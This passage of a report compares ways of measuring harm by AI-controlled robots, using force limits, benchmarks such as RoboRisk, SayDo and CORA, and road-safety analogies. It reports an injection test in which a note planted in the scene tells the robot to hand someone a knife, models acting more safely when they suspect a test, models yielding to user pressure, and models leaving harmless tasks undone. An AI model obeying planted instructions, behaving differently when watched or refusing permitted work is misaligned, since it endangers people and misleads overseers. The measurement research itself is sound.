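v is the impact speed and k is the stiffness of the tissue. Doubling the speed doubles the force. The standard takes the robot's mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 8 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 6 kg. A forearm counts as 2 kg, which makes μ 1.5 kg. If a shelf behind the forearm stops it from recoiling, μ rises to 6 kg and the peak force doubles. The force limit for a sustained squeeze is also no more than half the limit for a brief impact, so the log should record whether the person was trapped. Zanella and colleagues warn that the standard's estimate of robot mass is often too high and, in some arm positions, too low.

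Pressure also matters more than force when the contact is sharp. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites shoulder-muscle impact thresholds of 272 newtons for a cylinder and 168 newtons for a wedge. It found no standard for pinching and crushing by multi-fingered robot hands.

How often the same person gets hit may matter too. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), an unpublished draft report, allows brief contacts of up to 44 newtons at any frequency, but contacts of up to 120 newtons no more than once a day for the same person. Ten 100-newton bumps in a day would therefore pass if each hit a different worker, but not if they all hit the same one. Applying this rule requires a record of who was touched, which a rate per robot-hour doesn't include.

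The limits are uncertain. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from tests on 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz. Behrens and colleagues repeated those tests on 11 people with the same kind of contact surface, and the Mainz figures were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. At the abdomen, the Mainz figure was 335 newtons per square centimetre and theirs was 49. Until researchers resolve such differences, a small gap between two robots' grades is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

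Most of the volunteers also differed from the people a home robot might hurt most. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men, and Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues (2025), in a review, criticise the narrow demographics behind safety thresholds in general. In Behrens and colleagues' model, men's thigh muscles withstand about 60% more impact force than women's before pain begins, and the proposed limits are for a workforce assumed to be 70% male.

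These studies included no child volunteers. Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for robot manufacturers, excludes household products and service robots that deal with the public. ISO (2014) acknowledged in its standard for personal care robots that no exhaustive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits existed for impacts. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a robot working near a premature infant's head, which would need evidence specific to that infant's vulnerability. A grade based on healthy adults is best treated as a minimum for children and frail older people, and the operator should record the person's age group with each contact.

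### One index or separate limits

Designers need weights when a change makes one kind of harm rarer and another more common. Suppose that slowing B's arm would halve its fractures to 0.5 per 1,000 hours, but raise its bruises from 5 to 9 because the arm would spend longer near people. The score would go from 5 + w to 9 + 0.5w, which is an improvement if w is above 8. Separate rates show the same facts but aren't enough to decide whether to slow the arm. A designer who slows it has in effect decided that a fracture is worse than eight bruises, and an index lets others see and challenge that judgement.

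The main objection is that the index lets an operator offset a serious injury by reducing bruises, even though a worker with a fracture doesn't benefit when colleagues avoid bruises. Separate limits prevent this. ISO/TS 15066, for example, allows no injury from unintended contact, however productive the robot is. Similarly, SafeGate, the command filter in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, rejects any command that poses an unpreventable hazard rated "high" or worse, such as throwing a knife at a person, regardless of anything else about the task.

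Limits alone don't distinguish a robot just under every limit from one far below them all. It seems best to set separate limits for deaths and serious injuries, and to use a weighted index only to choose among the systems that meet them. For example, a limit of one fracture per 10,000 hours would rule out B, which now causes one per 1,000, even if it never bruised anyone. The operator should also publish the counts at each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights.

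## Measuring harm per task

An operator who sets a limit such as one fracture per 10,000 hours will find few published tests to check a robot against. Most robot safety benchmarks count harm per task instead:

harm rate per task = harmful runs ÷ all runs

A run is one attempt at a task, and a harmful run counts once whether the robot breaks one glass or six.

Researchers find it practical to count harm per task because each run starts from one instruction and a fixed arrangement of objects, and a person or a program can then label the whole run as harmful or not. Hours are much harder to compare. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that many simulators pause while the AI model computes. In one evaluation it cites, between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement took 55 minutes of computing on average.

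Someone deciding whether to give a job to a robot or a person should compare harm per task. Suppose a robot takes four minutes to clear a cup from a desk and a person takes ten seconds, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm per cup. Clearing 10,000 cups then leads to one harm event on average, whoever does the work. Measured per hour of work, the person would look 24 times as dangerous, only because the person clears cups faster.

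### RoboRisk

*LEASH* introduced the RoboRisk benchmark in November 2026. The benchmark has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical robot arm. General-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI control the arm. Every task contains a hazard from one of five categories. The table gives an example of each category, with the simulated harm rates of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

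| Category | Example | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level refusal | The user asks the robot to put a phone in water | 29 | 3 | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Plan repair | A laptop lies on the direct path of a full cup | 21 | 4 | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| Execution-time hazard | A cat jumps into the basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put there | 15 | 2 | 2.2% | 17.8% |
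| Injection | A note in the scene tells the robot to put a knife in someone's hand | 12 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Sequential memory | The user asks for a pan that was heated earlier | 15 | 2 | 0% | 2.2% |
| All | | 92 | 13 | 11.2% | 9.1% |

Human reviewers label each run as harm, safe success or safe incomplete. A run gets the harm label if the robot does harm, even if it finishes the job. For safe success, depending on the category, the robot has to refuse the phone task, take the cup around the laptop, stop when the cat appears, or ignore the note and finish its original job. In a memory task, it has to carry out the safe instructions and stop at the harmful one.

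The single harm label also covers near misses. A robot that carries milk over a phone gets the label even if nothing spills, and so does a robot that grasps a phone it should have refused to move, even if it then stops. The harm rate is therefore higher than the rate of actual injury or damage, by an unknown amount.

| Model | Harm, simulated | Safe success, simulated | Harm, physical | Safe success, physical |
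|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 78.99% | 15.38% | 69.23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 72.10% | 38.46% | 46.15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 23.19% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23.08% | 53.85% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 75.00% | 15.38% | 61.54% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 76.92% | 23.08% |

Each simulated rate comes from 276 runs, three per task. Astra had 31 harmful runs and Argon had 25. Each physical rate comes from only 13 runs, so a single run changes it by nearly eight percentage points. The two sets also cover different models. The researchers kept Luna off the physical arm because its movements had been unpredictable in early trials, so the physical results leave out a model that would probably have done badly.

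When a weak model repeatedly failed to pick something up in simulation, the researchers restarted the run with the object already in the gripper. They did this in 332 of 3,312 runs, 299 of them with Luna. Restarting this way makes sense in a test of judgement, but it probably raises Luna's harm rate above what it would be in a home, where a robot that failed to pick up a knife couldn't carry it over anyone's hand.

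Most models behaved differently near people on the physical arm than in simulation. In simulation, Astra safely carried sharp or heavy objects around a hand in 16 of 18 runs. On the physical arm, Astra, Sol, Opus and Argon all declined to move a cleaver past a mannequin's hand or to place a knife beside it. Grok tried both and caused harm each time. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models that had declined started immediately. Their refusals count as safe runs, which lowers the harm rate. Without those two tasks, Astra's physical rate would be 2 in 11, or 18%, instead of 15%.

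*LEASH* describes a safety layer of the same name that checks each task, each action and each irreversible step, such as opening the gripper, against camera images and written safety rules before the robot may proceed. With this layer, Astra had no harmful runs in simulation, and four models had none on the physical arm. However, zero harmful runs in 13 is still consistent with a true rate of about 20%.

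### BeSafe-Bench and AGENTSAFE

Other benchmarks also divide by runs or instructions but define harm differently. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts an unsafe event only if it changes something in the test environment, which excludes risky intentions that had no effect. Its safety rate is the share of runs that trigger none of the risks on a predefined list.

In Li and colleagues' household planning tasks, GPT-5 completed 66% of the jobs, but only 30% of its runs were safe. RoboBrain2.0, a model designed for robots, had the highest safety rate of the five models, at 36%. But a run can involve several safety conditions, such as turning off a stove and keeping food away from a cleaning product. When safety was measured per condition instead of per run, RoboBrain2.0 fell to fourth, meeting 44% of the conditions, and a version of Qwen3-VL rose from third to first, with 56%.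 RoboBrain2.0 probably broke more conditions in each unsafe run than the models that overtook it.

In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave simulated robots openly harmful commands, such as to set fire to the curtains. They report the share of all instructions that a model refused, the share it turned into a plan and the share it carried out. The share of harmful commands carried out is the nearest equivalent to a harm rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, turned 63% of the commands to harm a person into plans but carried out only 0.2% of them. A command can fail because the simulator doesn't support the action, so the 0.2% is weak evidence of restraint.

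### From hazardous tests to ordinary tasks

None of these figures is a deployment rate, because the researchers chose the tasks to be hazardous. Astra's 11.23% doesn't mean that one household job in nine would end in harm. It estimates the chance of harm once a hazard is present, much as engineers measure failures per demand for a protective system that seldom has to respond. An operator who wants the rate for ordinary work also needs to know how often each hazard comes up:

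harm per ordinary task = Σ P(situation) × P(harm | situation)

P(situation) is the share of ordinary tasks in which a situation occurs, and P(harm | situation) is the chance of harm when it does. The operator assigns every task to exactly one situation, multiplies the two probabilities for each situation, and adds up the results.

If 1 ordinary task in 1,000 contained a hazard like those in RoboRisk, in the same mix, Astra's rate would be 0.001 × 0.1123, or about 1.1 harmful tasks per 10,000 from these hazards. Runs by Astra and Sol took 245 seconds on average. At that pace, Astra would do about 15 tasks an hour and, if all of them were hazardous, would do harm about 1.6 times an hour. In ordinary work, with a hazard in 1 task in 1,000, these hazards would lead it to do harm about 1.6 times per 1,000 hours.

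The other 999 tasks carry some risk too. If the robot had even a 0.1% chance of dropping or breaking something in each, they would add 10 harmful tasks per 10,000, about nine times as many as the special hazards. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which adds safety checks to existing benchmarks of robot skill, gives some reason to take this risk seriously. Fifteen robot-control models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke a safety rule. Some of those violations, such as nudging a nearby object, would not meet a sensible definition of harm, so the figures can't be used directly in the formula.

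Which model is safer can also depend on the mix of situations. Argon has the lower overall rate in RoboRisk, but Astra does much better on execution-time hazards, the sudden events that make up 16% of the simulated tasks. If their share were above about 27% and the other categories kept their relative proportions, Astra would have the lower overall rate. Two imaginary homes with only plan-repair and execution-time hazards show the effect.

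| Per 10,000 ordinary tasks | Quiet flat | Home with children and pets |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks needing plan repair | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks with an execution-time hazard | 2 | 30 |
| Harmful tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Harmful tasks, Gemini 4 Argon | 4.8 | 9.8 |

The flat's owner should prefer Argon, and the family should prefer Astra. The evidence for this reversal is thin because it depends on Argon doing harm in 8 of 45 runs with an execution-time hazard and Astra doing harm in 1.

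An operator could estimate how often each situation occurs by filming the robot doing ordinary jobs, at its normal speed and under supervision, and counting the situations that arise. Filming people doing the same jobs would probably give too low a count for some hazards. A person carries a knife across a kitchen in a few seconds, but a robot may take a minute or more, which gives a child much longer to reach for the knife. Factories and hospitals also lack good figures for the other half of the formula, because safety tests for robots are concentrated in household simulators, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

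Even in the right setting, a test may understate the chance of harm. Dong and colleagues describe RT-Safe, a benchmark in which researchers compared a simulator that paused while the model was thinking with one that kept running. Task completion was about the same in both, but collisions rose 12.3-fold when the simulator kept running. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes, such as moving a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others.

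### Length, difficulty and boundaries

The time a task takes can vary between agents. Dong and colleagues cite an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra took 397 seconds per task on average, while a smaller model called ZAP took 146 seconds and succeeded equally often. If both did harm in the same share of tasks, ZAP would do harm 2.7 times as often per hour.

Harm per task also depends on how difficult the tasks are. A supplier whose robot does harm in 11 of 100 hard tasks can report 1.1% instead of 11% by adding 900 easy tasks in which nothing goes wrong. Buyers should compare robots on the same list of tasks, or ask for a separate rate for each type of task.

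The operator also has to decide what counts as one task. "Clean the kitchen" could be a single task or twenty. If each of the twenty parts has an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance of harm during the whole job is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Two operators with identical robots could therefore truthfully report harm rates of 1% and 18% per task. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting rule violations at each step alongside the outcome of the run, which would make such differences in task definition easier to spot.

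A task's end can be equally arbitrary. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulation running for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal, to catch an orange that rolls off its plate or a bottle that topples from a shelf. That is long enough for the orange, but it might miss slower harms, such as a hot iron scorching a shirt.

Refusals raise the same problem, because users often insist. In *SayDo*, a simulated operator responds to each refusal with up to three rounds of pressure, such as saying that a Salmonella culture will be fine in the fridge. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot step by step, it followed the dangerous instruction without pressure in 2 of 220 runs and gave way to pressure in another 54. Its unsafe rate is therefore 1% if the task ends at the first refusal and 25% if the task includes the pressure that follows. The higher figure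 is more useful to a laboratory manager, who cares whether the robot eventually carries out the instruction.

Sometimes a run never reaches the hazard it is meant to test. In one *SayDo* task, the robot knocks over a bacterial culture during an earlier job and is tested on whether it then stops and reports the spill. Two GPT models refused the earlier job, so Alt left their runs out. In the full robot simulator, the remaining four models acted unsafely in 39 of 40 runs, or 98%. Counting the 20 excluded runs as safe would lower the rate to 65%, but that rate would measure whether models avoid a spill as well as how they respond to one.

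### Refusals and safe success

A robot that refuses every task has a harm rate of zero, and Luo and colleagues warn that a robot can also have a low violation rate because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the job. Li and colleagues saw this in smartphone tests, where an old version of GPT-4 had a safety rate of 79% but completed only 26% of its tasks. They consider such safety rates artificially inflated because the models rarely got far enough to do harm.

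Benchmarks therefore report safe success beside the harm rate:

safe success rate = runs that succeed without harm ÷ all runs

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. This distinguishes a robot that stops because it is unsure (a safe failure) from one that drops a plate (an unsafe failure).

Safe success rates also need careful interpretation, because refusing a task sometimes counts as a success. In RoboRisk, refusing is correct for 29 of the 92 simulated tasks, so a switched-off robot would score 0% harm and 32% safe success. GPT-6 Luna did worse on both measures, with 61% harm and 23% safe success. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, did no harm in an adapted set of 13 tasks and had a safe success rate of 28%, while a switched-off robot would have scored 23%.

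Every RoboRisk task contains a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model refuses harmless work. Alt tested this by pairing each dangerous scene with a harmless copy, such as one with a sterile culture or a wooden spoon in place of the knife. With models controlling the robot step by step, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20% of the harmless tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra 28%, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models. Some of these failures were mechanical, since 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks followed a failed robot command. Each of the six models either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the dangerous scenes or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

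Somebody still has to do the jobs that a robot leaves undone. If a person does them, then

harm per job = robot's harm rate + share left undone × person's harm rate

Suppose a robot does harm in 2 of every 10,000 tasks it receives and leaves 20% undone, and a person who does harm in 5 of every 10,000 tasks does the rest. The total is 2 + 0.2 × 5, or 3 per 10,000, compared with 5 if the person did everything. A robot that refuses every task does no harm itself, but the total is still 5 because the person does all the tasks.

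The calculation is less favourable if the robot refuses the most dangerous jobs. Suppose the person's rate is still 5 per 10,000 overall, but 15 per 10,000 on the jobs the robot refuses. The total is then 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5, the same as without the robot. An operator should therefore record which tasks the robot refuses as well as how many.

### Flights and surgical operations

Aviation and surgery have used similar rates for decades. Accidents per flight is a sensible measure because much of the danger comes from take-off and landing, and a flight normally has one of each. A ten-hour flight is therefore not ten times as risky as a one-hour flight. A robot may likewise be most dangerous when it picks things up and lets go of them, but the number of times it does this varies far more from task to task.

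Surgery is a closer comparison, because operations vary widely in difficulty. Hospitals commonly count deaths within 30 days of an operation, including those after discharge. They report different procedures separately, and careful comparisons adjust for patients' age and illnesses, since a surgeon who takes the hardest cases will usually have more deaths. Weighting robot tests by how often each situation occurs serves a similar purpose.

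Surgeons can also improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients, a long-standing worry about publishing individual death rates. Those patients are left out of the surgeon's denominator, whereas a task that a robot refuses stays in the benchmark's denominator as a safe run. Robot operators could adopt surgery's fixed follow-up period and its separate rates for each procedure. Neither would help much with a job such as patrolling a warehouse all night, which has no natural unit of work to count.

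## Measuring harm per action

A patrol robot still issues commands all night, so its operator could count those instead of tasks:

harm rate per action = harmful actions ÷ all actions

If a safety filter blocks some of the actions that the AI model proposes, the denominator can be every proposed action or only the ones the machine carried out. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, define both rates for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping:

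harm per proposed action = harmful actions carried out ÷ all actions proposed

harm per executed action = harmful actions carried out ÷ all actions carried out

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. Blocking more actions affects the two rates differently.

| Filter | Actions blocked | Harmful actions carried out | Harm per proposed action | Harm per executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
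| None | 0 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| Random | 500 | 25 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Accurate | 100 | 10 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Overcautious | 500 | 10 | 1% | 2% |

The random filter halves the rate per proposed action, even though it is no better than chance at picking out harmful actions. The rate per executed action stays at 5%, which correctly reflects this lack of skill. The overcautious filter blocks the same 40 harmful actions as the accurate one, plus 400 more harmless ones. Its rate per executed action is therefore nearly twice as high, although it lets through no more harm. It seems best to publish one of the rates with the share of proposed actions that were executed. Readers can then calculate the other, because the rate per proposed action is the rate per executed action multiplied by that share.

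Harm per proposed action is easy to confuse with harm per action carried out. CORA's filter lets a user set a limit on harm, such as 1%. Feng and colleagues describe this as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but their formula limits harm per proposed action. If the filter blocked half of all proposed actions, 2% of those carried out could be harmful without breaking a 1% limit. Harm per proposed action can't be the higher of the two rates, yet for GPT-5 the paper reports 0.40% per proposed action and 0.34% per action carried out, so at least one of those figures doesn't follow the formulas.

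### Predicted movements and physical events

A robot test may count a movement as an "unsafe action" even if no robot carried it out. *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 robot-control models on 1,200 artificial scenes in which a robot should stay still. The researchers took real footage of robot arms and used AI tools to add a danger, such as a knife near a human hand or an overfull sink under a tap. Each model received a picture and an instruction, and predicted a movement. The movement counted as unsafe if any of six movement values exceeded 0.01 at any point, so almost any motion failed.

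Ten of the models moved in every scene. Yin and colleagues then trained another one, WoG, on 6,000 dangerous scenes where the correct response was not to move and 6,000 clips of ordinary work. Its unsafe-action rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67% (95% confidence interval 8.1% to 11.5%). The new rate ranged from 0.5% in scenes with a human hand to 18% in scenes where an object could fall. The training also lowered WoG's average success rate on one set of ordinary simulated tasks from 74% to 64%.

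The test shows that these models rarely stay still when faced with a danger, and that training can change this in similar scenes. It doesn't estimate how many people a robot would injure, because it counts moving the knife away from the hand as unsafe, just as it would count stabbing the hand. The dangerous training scenes were all artificial and the safe ones all real, so WoG may partly have learned to stay still when a picture looks edited. Yin and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

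*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma et al., 2026) instead labels actions by the physical events that follow. Its unit is a sequence of 16 motor commands, lasting about a second. The researchers took recordings of robots doing a job correctly, altered the next movement (for example, by opening the gripper slightly so that the object slips) and ran the result in a simulator or on a real arm. A sequence counts as hazardous if the robot hits something it shouldn't or drops an object. Some near misses count too, such as bringing a sharp object within 5 cm of a model animal. About 29% of the 25,434 labelled sequences were hazardous, but as in RoboRisk, the researchers created the hazards on purpose.

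Safe-Guard, a filter trained on the labels, predicts the outcome of each sequence and makes the arm retreat if it predicts a high risk. In 400 simulated trials, it reduced the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. A smaller run also tested a random filter that rejected as many sequences as Safe-Guard. In that run's more varied scenes, random rejection reduced the share of hazardous trials only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard reduced it to 10.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right sequences to reject. Reporting these results per trial makes sense because each retreat changes which actions the robot takes next.

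### From one action to a whole task

A very low rate per action can still add up to a substantial risk over a long task. If each action has a chance p of causing harm, the chance that it causes none is 1 − p. If the actions are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without harm is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of harm during the task = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of harm per action, p, is 1 in 10,000, a 20-action task like robot A's has a 0.2% chance of harm, and a 200-action task like robot B's has a 2% chance. B's risk per action would have to be about a tenth of A's for their tasks to be equally safe. The total risk over n actions is roughly n × p when that risk is small. Over 10,000 actions, n × p would give 100%, but the exact formula gives 63%.

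The formula needs no assumption of independence if p can change from one action to the next. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a general version for software agents, which amounts to

chance of harm = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance of harm at the first action, p₂ is the chance of harm at the second if the first did none, and so on. But an operator usually knows only the average rate per action, and putting that into the simpler formula can give a badly wrong answer.

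Results from *CAPSafe* show how much the error can vary. The benchmark's household scenes contain 12 potential hazards on average. In a test of older models on single actions, GPT-5-mini recognised 97.4% of the unsafe ones. If its misses were independent, it would avoid all 12 hazards in 0.974^12, or 73%, of scenes. This is close to the 70% of tasks for which it produced safe plans when given safety guidance and a chance to revise. GPT-4.1 recognised 78.4% of unsafe actions, which predicts only 5% safe plans, but 60% of its plans were safe. Its mistakes probably overlap a lot, since a model that doesn't recognise a hazard is likely to miss it wherever it appears. Some plans may also never go near some of the hazards.

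### Why actions aren't independent

Errors tend to cluster. In tests of language-model reasoning, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found an error rate of 8.9% in steps after an error and 3.1% in steps after a correct one. Harder problems may explain part of the difference, because they produce more errors throughout. Wang and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an experiment in which inserting false results into a model's history made its later answers less accurate.

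When harmful actions cluster, the simple formula can overestimate the share of tasks with harm. Suppose a robot does 10,000 tasks of 200 actions each, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, for a total of 200 harmful actions. If these are independent, about 2% of tasks contain at least one. If they come in runs of four because the robot keeps pushing against the same shelf, about 50 tasks, or 0.5%, are affected.

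The operator also has to decide whether four pushes are four harmful actions or one harm event. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a study of simulated robots that navigate through buildings, records both. A "collision step" is a movement that the simulator cuts short because something is in the way, and a "collision event" is an unbroken run of such steps. Counting events is closer to how people count accidents, but counting steps shows whether the robot stops after the first contact.

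A later action can also correct an earlier error before anyone gets hurt. In an example from *EMBGuard* (2026), wiping a sink is unsafe while an electric blender is in it, but the robot can first move the blender to the countertop. Wang and colleagues use a simple model in which an agent makes an error in 3% of steps, and each step it spends in error has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure. The agent's chance of getting through 100 steps without such a failure is about 10% if it never recovers, and about 60% if it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step.

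Software agents can complete long jobs far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of short segments attempted separately. If failures were independent, it would have a 35% chance of completing 20 in a row, but it succeeded 72.7% of the time. Part of the gap exists because the benchmark doesn't recheck every intermediate result in a long job. A robot has less room for recovery, since it can move a glass back from the edge of a table but can't undo the damage if the glass breaks.

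Some harms come from a sequence of actions that are harmless individually. Shan and colleagues describe a slip that builds up over many commands and a push that moves an object off its support only in combination with later commands. Safe-Guard therefore scores the risk of each whole sequence as well as each command in it. When the part of the model that scores whole sequences was removed, it detected 91.7% of hazards, down from 94.3%. CORA's test can't measure these harms because Feng and colleagues designed its tasks so that an annotator could identify each harmful step without seeing what happened next.

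Even when an accident has a clear moment of impact, it can be hard to tell which action caused it. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) marks several moments in 438 videos of robots causing household hazards, including when the danger first became visible, when it became unavoidable and when the impact occurred. An analyst who blames the command issued at impact may be choosing one that came too late to affect the outcome.

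A robot can also do harm by failing to act. If it leaves a burner on after cooking, every action it took may have been safe, so the numerator has no harmful action to include. In *CAPSafe*, an average of 19% of the unsafe tasks had only hazards left behind at the end. An operator who counts only harmful actions would record these tasks as safe. One solution is to check the room when the robot finishes and count anything left in a dangerous state as an event for the whole task.

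### What counts as one action

The size of an action varies widely between systems. In *CAPSafe*, an action is a whole skill, such as wiping a surface or closing a cabinet, and a task needs about 22 of them. Shan and colleagues use a movement of about a second. For a low-level controller, each motor command may count as an action. If a robot takes five seconds to put a glass on a shelf, issues 16 commands a second, and breaks the glass once in every 1,000 attempts, its rate is one breakage per 1,000 skills, per 5,000 one-second movements, or per 80,000 motor commands.

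| What counts as an action | Actions per attempt | Harm rate per action |
|---|---|---|
| Whole skill | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One-second movement | 5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Motor command | 80 | 1 in 80,000 |

All three rates describe the same robot breaking the same number of glasses. A supplier could halve the last rate by sending commands twice as often, without changing how the arm moves. Adding harmless actions, such as extra glances with the camera, would also lower the rate.

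Longer actions can also make a model look worse. In Yin and colleagues' test, one prediction covered from 1 to 32 steps, depending on the model, and motion at any step made the whole prediction unsafe. OpenVLA, which predicted a single step, had the lowest unsafe rate of the 13 models before the safety training, at 95.67%. It may have done slightly better partly because it had fewer chances to move.

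Fixing the duration of an action solves the splitting problem, but it turns the measure into a rate per unit of time. If each action lasts one second, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one harm event about every 2.8 hours of continuous movement, which sounds much worse.

### Finding faults and comparing versions

Rates per action are most useful to the engineers who build a system, because they can calculate a separate rate for each type of action. Suppose a robot causes 12 harm events in 100,000 actions, and 9 of those events happen during the 5,000 actions in which it releases an object. The rate is then 18 per 10,000 for releases and about 0.3 per 10,000 for all other actions, so the engineers should work on releases first. They could not see this difference in a rate per task, which combines all the actions in a task.

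Luo and colleagues found differences of this kind between stages of a robot's work. With ordinary instructions, every model they tested broke safety rules in at least 88% of the tests of the stage before the robot moved the target object. In tests of the stage after the robot put the object down, the lowest violation rate was 39%, for GR00T. GR00T also had the lowest overall success rate, so its violation rate may be low partly because it seldom finished the job.

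The action during which harm occurs isn't always the one that needs fixing. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was 67% of the run's length. If robots behave similarly, one may drop a plate because of a bad grasp many actions earlier. Engineers should therefore log both the action during which the harm happened and their best estimate of the action that caused it.

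Per-action rates also work well for comparing two versions of the same system if engineers keep the action boundaries fixed and test both versions on the same jobs. They should still report the number of actions per task. Suppose an update removes half of a robot's actions, all of them harmless, and the robot still injures people 20 times over the same jobs. Its harm rate per action doubles, even though the robot is no more dangerous than before.

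## Measuring harm per hour, per mile and per hour near people

A patrol robot's operator could also divide harm by working hours, which are easy to read from a log. The operator of a delivery robot could use miles instead. Road-safety researchers have argued for decades over which is better. The choice matters whenever the people or machines in a comparison move at different speeds, because

harm rate per hour = harm rate per mile × average speed in miles per hour

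### Time against distance

Walking, cycling and driving show how large the effect can be. *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) divided deaths in England from 2007 to 2009 by distances from a national travel survey, then used average speeds to convert the results to rates per hour. These are the figures for men.

| | Average speed | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per million hours |
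|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 39 km/h | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| Cycling | 12.2 km/h | 37 | 0.45 |
| Walking | 4.2 km/h | 61 | 0.26 |

Walking is 16 times as deadly as driving per kilometre but only 1.7 times as deadly per hour. Switching from kilometres to hours also makes cycling, rather than walking, the most dangerous of the three. Mindell and colleagues prefer hours, partly because people in many countries spend about an hour a day travelling, however they travel. The European Transport Safety Council, quoted by Wundersitz and Hutchinson, prefers distance because travellers decide how to cover a certain distance, not how to spend a certain amount of time. Both arguments are reasonable, since distance suits a delivery company with a fixed round to complete and time suits a security company that needs a robot on site all night.

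Much of the dispute is about older drivers, who tend to drive more slowly. Chipman and colleagues (1993, cited by Wundersitz and Hutchinson) compared crash rates in Ontario per driver, per kilometre and per unit of driving time. Older women had a high rate per kilometre, but men and women over 60 had very similar rates per unit of time. Young men had high rates by every measure. In a survey of 3,686 Ontario drivers, men drove 50% further than women but spent only 30% more time driving, so their average speed was about 15% higher. If a man and a woman driving at those average speeds had the same crash rate per hour, her rate per kilometre would be about 15% higher than his.

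Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, found a similar pattern in US driver deaths from 2002 to 2012. The table shows how many times higher the death rate was for drivers aged 70 and over than for those in their sixties.

| Denominator | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Hours | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Trips | 1.30 | 1.54 |
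| "Risk-exposure density" | 1.09 | 1.22 |

Women aged 70 and over averaged about 21 mph, compared with 27 mph for women in their sixties. Rolison and Moutari attribute such differences to urban streets, where junctions and stopping traffic create more chances to crash in each mile. They account for this with a density measure, which multiplies minutes per mile by the number of trips. But a driver who makes 800 one-mile trips a year gets the same density as one who makes 800 ten-mile trips at the same speed, even though the second spends ten times as long on the road. The low ratios in the last row are therefore weak evidence that age makes little difference. The death rates also partly reflect frailty, since an older driver is more likely to die in an equally severe crash.

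*Measures of exposure to road traffic injury risk* (2013) compared four denominators for injuries in Catalonia on a working day in 2006: hours that people spent travelling (person-hours), residents, registered vehicles and vehicle-kilometres. Compared with injuries per person-hour, injuries per resident may understate the risk to groups who travel little. Injuries per vehicle may understate it for buses and for motorcyclists who make many short trips, and injuries per vehicle-kilometre may understate it in regions where many people walk or use public transport. The study recommends measuring how much people move rather than how much vehicles do.

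The choice between time and distance doesn't always matter. *Comparing distance and time as driving exposure measures* (2020) found that the two measures gave similar fatal-crash ratios for US drivers in 2016 and 2017, whether it grouped the drivers by age, sex, time of day or day of the week. It put everyone aged 65 or over in one group, which may have hidden the slower driving of people well past 70.

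Even supporters of measuring exposure by time admit that it has a drawback. If an analyst treats the hourly crash rate as fixed, driving faster appears to prevent crashes because the trip ends sooner. Wundersitz and Hutchinson point out that this contradicts what researchers know about speed and crash risk.

### Low-mileage bias

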